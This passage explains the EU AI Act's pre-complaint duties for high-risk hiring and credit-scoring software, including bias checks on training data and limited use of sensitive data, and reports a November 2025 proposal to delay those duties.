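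The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes software as high-risk if it is used to recruit or judge job applicants, or to assess people's creditworthiness for purposes other than detecting fraud. Developers of these systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, if they cannot find and correct the bias any other way. The Act can therefore require developers to make a correction that the FTC would want users to know about.

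The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. Under the proposal, the duties for hiring and credit systems would start in December 2027 at the latest.
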